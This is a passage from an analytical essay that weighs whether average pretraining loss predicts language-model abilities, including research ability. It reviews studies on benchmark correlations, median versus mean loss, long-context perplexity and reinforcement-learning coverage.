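For knowledge and common sense, the correlation stopped improving once the text sample reached about 3 million characters, or roughly 750,000 tokens. If one token in 100,000 were research-relevant, a sample of that size would contain only seven or eight such tokens. So few could hardly have affected the result, so average loss clearly tracked ability here without depending on rare tokens.

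The mathematics result is the closest to research, since models that predicted mathematics papers better also solved more problems. But the problems came from school lessons, exams and competitions, and solving them is much easier than writing the papers. The relationship was also significantly weaker when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with loss on general web pages. This is a problem for the Direct Approach because its scaling law applies to mostly general text.

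Later work has qualified the result. In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) repeated the programming comparison with newer models and found no clear correlation. They suspected that the tests were at fault, because some models could write working code but gave it in the wrong format or left placeholders in it, while others had seen practice questions during pretraining. They therefore trained every model briefly on the same 4,995 examples to teach it the format, and used a wider range of programming tests.

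With these changes, bits per character had a correlation of −0.956 with the logarithm of the score, rather than with the score itself. Equal reductions in bits per character therefore multiplied the score by about the same factor. If a reduction of 0.05 bits raised a weak model's score from 10 to 15 per cent, the same reduction would raise a better model's from 40 to 60. Small late reductions in loss could then raise scores more than large early ones. The shape of the curve is less certain than the correlation, because Xuyang and colleagues chose the logarithm after comparing how well the data fitted with and without it.

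Test scores can also depend on vocabulary. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, trained models on different web collections with the same recipe and compared the word frequencies in each collection with those in each test. When they compared three collections using their largest models, with 3.4 billion parameters, a closer match in word frequencies went with higher accuracy on all eight tests they compared.

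They then selected documents whose words better matched seven of the tests. Average accuracy on those seven rose as the match got closer, but accuracy on four other tests showed no such trend. A developer can therefore raise a benchmark score without making a model more capable in general. Some of the agreement between loss on matched text and test scores may also come from shared vocabulary rather than shared reasoning.

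### Average and median loss

*When Mean CE Fails* (Guo, Dennis and colleagues, May 2026) describes a setting in which average loss almost completely failed to rank models. The setting was distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce the probabilities a teacher model gives to possible next tokens.

Some of the student models learned from only the teacher's most likely tokens. Suppose a teacher gives "cat" a probability of 0.5, "dog" 0.3, and many other words the remaining 0.2. A student that learns from the top two is trained to give "cat" 0.625, "dog" 0.375 and every other word zero. It becomes better at predicting likely words, but its loss is very large if the real text continues with "fox".

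The teacher and its four students each had about 34 million parameters and trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. A larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, rated 200 story continuations from each of the five on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Model | Average loss | Median loss | 95th percentile of loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1.442 | 0.609 | 5.57 | 2.01 |
| Student, all tokens | 1.489 | 0.632 | 5.73 | 1.92 |
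| Student, top 40 tokens | 1.520 | 0.620 | 5.88 | 1.97 |
| Student, top 15 tokens | 1.568 | 0.596 | 6.37 | 2.00 |
| Student, top 5 tokens | 1.708 | 0.525 | 7.82 | 2.06 |

Students with higher average loss received better ratings. The student with the highest average loss wrote the best stories and had the lowest median loss. Its lead over the student that learned from all tokens was statistically significant, but its lead over the teacher was not.

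Guo and colleagues also rated each model at two earlier points in training, which gave 15 checkpoints. The rank correlation with rating was only −0.186 for average loss, but −0.911 for median loss. In a comparison set of 18 checkpoints from ordinary training runs that differed only in model size, learning rate and length of training, the correlation for average loss was −0.977.

A few very hard tokens explain much of the difference. Tokens with a loss above 10 nats made up 0.4 per cent of the text for the teacher and 2.9 per cent for the top-5 student, so they added at least 0.29 nats to that student's average. A loss of 10 nats means a probability of about 1 in 22,000. The student would hardly ever write such tokens itself, so failing to predict them did little harm to its stories.

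Almost any percentile of loss from the 10th to the 80th ranked the distilled models much more accurately than average loss did, while the 90th and 95th were unreliable. Quality in this experiment therefore tracked loss on typical tokens rather than hard ones, which is evidence against the idea that the hardest tokens matter most to what a model can do.

However, it is limited evidence about research. The models were tiny, with about 8 or 34 million parameters, and a slightly odd word doesn't ruin a children's story the way a false step ruins a proof. Research-relevant tokens are also not necessarily hard ones, as the "not" in the decay example showed. The median is even less sensitive to rare tokens than the average.

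Selecting by median loss did not always give the better model either. In another experiment, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 120 invented facts and tested it with reworded questions. Between the fourth and twelfth passes through the data, average loss rose by 60 per cent while accuracy fell by only about 3 points. Across all 12 passes, median loss correlated much more strongly with the error rate than average loss did (0.84 against 0.27). Yet average loss was lowest on the fourth pass, when accuracy was highest, and median loss was lowest on the last. Guo and colleagues recommend reporting the average, the median and the 95th percentile together.

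### Key tokens in long documents

Average loss is also a less reliable measure of ability on long documents. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) says that perplexity on short texts is a good guide to performance on short tasks, but three groups of researchers found that perplexity on long texts did not show how well models understood them.

*What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to averaging. Most tokens in a long document are predictable from the last few sentences, so the average hides the few that depend on something much earlier. Its alternative, LongPPL, compares the loss on each token with and without the distant context, then calculates perplexity from only the tokens for which that context matters. The survey reports that perplexity on long documents, measured this way, again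 correlated well with test performance.

The same dilution affects research-relevant tokens, and LongPPL shows that a measure built from the right tokens can overcome it. But tokens that depend on distant context are easy to find automatically, because a researcher can remove the context and see which predictions get worse. Nobody can remove scientific reasoning from a model in the same way. The nearest equivalent is to add reasoning before each prediction, which takes a lot of compute and also improves predictions of tokens that have nothing to do with science.

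The key tokens also have to suit the ability being tested. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) applied LongPPL to different styles of short step-by-step reasoning. LongPPL's rank correlations were 0.60 and 0.62 in two configurations, compared with 0.82 for plain perplexity.

Giving some tokens more weight in training has had modest benefits. *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* (Helm, Daheim and Gurevych, 2025) extended the context of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from about 8,000 tokens to 32,000. The training gave more weight to tokens whose probability changed most when the model was given more of the preceding text. The best weighting scheme for LongBench, a long-document test, raised the score from 44.4 to 46.5 but lowered the score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 63.4 to 60.2. A different scheme improved each score by less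 than a point.

### Equal loss with unequal ability

Two models can also have the same average loss but different abilities. Liu, Xie and colleagues showed this in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022), using artificial text whose true probabilities they could calculate. They therefore knew the lowest possible loss and could train models to nearly reach it.

At that point the models' predictions were nearly identical, but their performance on other tasks differed. Larger models did better than smaller ones, and models kept improving on the tasks when training continued after the loss had stopped falling. Models trained with an added objective designed to harm their performance on these tasks did worse at the same loss. Liu and colleagues found that the better models had settled in flatter regions of the loss, where small changes to the parameters barely change it.

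This resembles nostalgebraist's sliver scenario, in which important abilities develop while the loss hardly moves. However, these models predicted missing words in simplified text, and researchers then trained them further or fitted a classifier to their internal features. Du and colleagues argue that the result may not apply to large language models, because these are still far from the lowest possible loss.

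Newer evidence comes from more ordinary training. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varied weight decay, a setting that shrinks a model's parameters slightly at each training step, and then fine-tuned the models on reasoning tasks. Models with lower pretraining loss usually did better. But in three of the five groups, some models with similar loss performed differently, and in three groups, some models with lower loss did worse.

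Average loss can also prefer the less accurate of two models, because it depends on confidence as well as accuracy. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, analyse a model that answers yes-or-no questions with the same confidence *c* every time. If it is right on a share *a* of them, then

average loss = −*a* ln *c* − (1 − *a*) ln(1 − *c*)

A model that is right 80 per cent of the time with a confidence of 0.80 has an average loss of 0.50 nats. A model that is right 85 per cent of the time with a confidence of 0.99 has a higher loss, 0.70, because each confident error adds so much to the average. When Veličković and colleagues followed small models through training, they found that less accurate models had lower loss mainly when the test data differed from the training data. This is a concern for research because new results often differ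 from anything in the training text.

They also prove an extreme form of dilution. If a transformer of a common type can confidently copy one long string of digits, it must copy another long string wrongly with almost the same average loss. For example, a model that copies 10,000 zeros perfectly may fail when the last digit is a one, yet a loss of 5 nats on that digit raises the average by only 0.0005 nats.

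In these studies, average loss generally ranks models well by tested ability when they differ mainly in size and how long they trained. This was true of Du and colleagues' models, the ordinary checkpoints in Guo and colleagues' experiment and the OPT models. The relation weakens when developers change the training data, the training objective (as in Rho-1) or what happens after pretraining.

Huang and colleagues' result is a partial exception, because their models had trained on different data. They probably got this result because most developers were using similar web text at the time and because they measured loss on text matched to each test. Neither condition necessarily holds for a forecast about research.

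### Better prediction and truth

There is also a more general argument that average loss and ability must eventually stop improving together. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people write, whether or not it is true. Suppose 90 per cent of the web pages that mention a certain battle give the wrong date. A model that reproduces this split has an expected loss of 0.33 nats on the date. A model that gives the correct date a probability of 0.90 has a loss of 2.08 nats, so training pushes the model towards the wrong date.

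The same applies to discoveries. If a model had worked out a proof of a famous conjecture, it would still get the lowest loss by predicting that a typical web page calls the conjecture open. On this view, a model's predictions and its grasp of the truth improve together at first, because a model that knows no facts or grammar is bad at both. Later, more of the remaining improvement in prediction comes from imitating people's mistakes and habits more exactly. Average loss could then keep falling without the model getting better at discovering things.

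One reply is that imitating mistakes can take knowledge. A model has to know both the common error and the right answer to predict a student's mistake and the teacher's correction. Being right also lowers loss on a great deal of text, including worked solutions, working computer programs and papers that report new proofs. A model that could derive a new theorem would have a lower loss on the paper that announced it.

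Chess provides a small test of the argument. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained models to predict the moves in ordinary human games, mistakes included, and then tested them on puzzles with one best move. In the range tested, models that predicted human moves better also solved more puzzles, although the models were small and rarely solved the hardest ones.

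The argument is more convincing about what a model writes by default than about what it could be trained to do. A model may have learned enough to find a proof and still not produce one when asked, because a proof is not the most likely continuation. Developers can change this by rewarding correct answers after pretraining.

### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

Reinforcement learning needs a model that sometimes gets the right answer. Average loss is an imperfect guide to this. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, propose measuring how often a model gives a good response far too little probability:

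coverage failure at *N* = the share of responses that are at least *N* times as likely in the data as under the model

If the failure rate is low, about *N* attempts will usually include a good response. The KL divergence is the mean of the logarithm of the same ratio, and a mean may not show how the failures are distributed.

Suppose two hypothetical models are tested on problems that each have one right answer. Model A assigns every right answer a probability of 1/3. Model B assigns the right answer a probability of 1 on 90% of the problems and 0.0001 on the other 10%.

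| Model | Mean loss per answer (nats) | Solved in one attempt | Solved in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.10 | 33% | 98% |
| B | 0.92 | 90% | 90% |

Model B has the lower loss and does better on the first attempt. But reinforcement learning can improve model A on every problem. Model B will almost never produce a right answer to learn from on a tenth of the problems. In an experiment on a graph problem, Chen and colleagues found that loss kept falling during training while coverage sometimes got worse.

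Other work supports giving a model several attempts per problem when testing it. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to early pretraining checkpoints. Checkpoints that could solve more mathematics problems at least once in a fixed number of attempts generally solved more after this training.

Pretraining loss can still be very informative if the later training is the same. In the chess study, Shen and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of reasoning written as sequences of moves, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles. They fitted the results with

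score = *f*(pretraining loss) + *g* × log₁₀(*C* / *C*₀)

where *C* is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, *C*₀ is a fixed reference amount, and *g* is the gain from each tenfold increase. The strength of the rank correlation between pretraining loss and the score rose from 0.93 at a small amount of reinforcement learning to 0.99 at a large one. Checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter language model, trained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text, showed a similar pattern on mathematics problems.

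This extends indirect tracking to models trained with reinforcement learning, but mainly where scale was the only difference in pretraining. Because of the formula's second term, pretraining loss alone does not determine the final score. A model with a higher loss can overtake one with a lower loss if it gets enough additional reinforcement learning, and its pretraining loss will not reflect the gain. On hard puzzles, this training sometimes promoted correct moves that the model had previously given a probability below 5 per cent, but it also made some wrong moves more likely.

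Reinforcement learning may be especially useful for rare skills. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) analyses a simple model trained on data in which only a share *p* of examples include worked reasoning. When *p* is below one third, the model learns poorly from pretraining alone, but the number of rounds of reinforcement learning it needs to reach perfect accuracy grows only as the logarithm of (1 − *p*)/*p*. Cutting the share from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 would raise that logarithm by only about two thirds. The proof applies to a linear model, far simpler than the ones developers use, and requires the model to have already learned something from the rare examples during pretraining.

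By late 2026, AI models had proved major open theorems, so they can do research, at least in mathematics. They acquired this ability even though research-relevant tokens are rare in human writing. The proofs are much weaker evidence about whether average pretraining loss would have revealed the ability, because such models normally go through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after pretraining, and pretraining loss doesn't measure what those later stages add.

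Laboratories also rarely publish the pretraining loss of their strongest models, so outsiders cannot plot loss against theorems proved, as Du and colleagues did with test scores. They also cannot tell whether these models came close to the 0.017 nats of reducible loss that the Direct Approach requires. A loss well above that figure would not refute the method, which gives only an upper bound on the compute needed.

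Training after pretraining may also work unusually well in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof and reward a correct one. In an experimental science, the reward may not be available until an experiment is finished. A model with a given pretraining loss could therefore end up with very different research abilities in the two fields. An AI lab could test this by giving several of its own base models identical further training and comparing their pretraining losses with their success on unsolved problems in each field.
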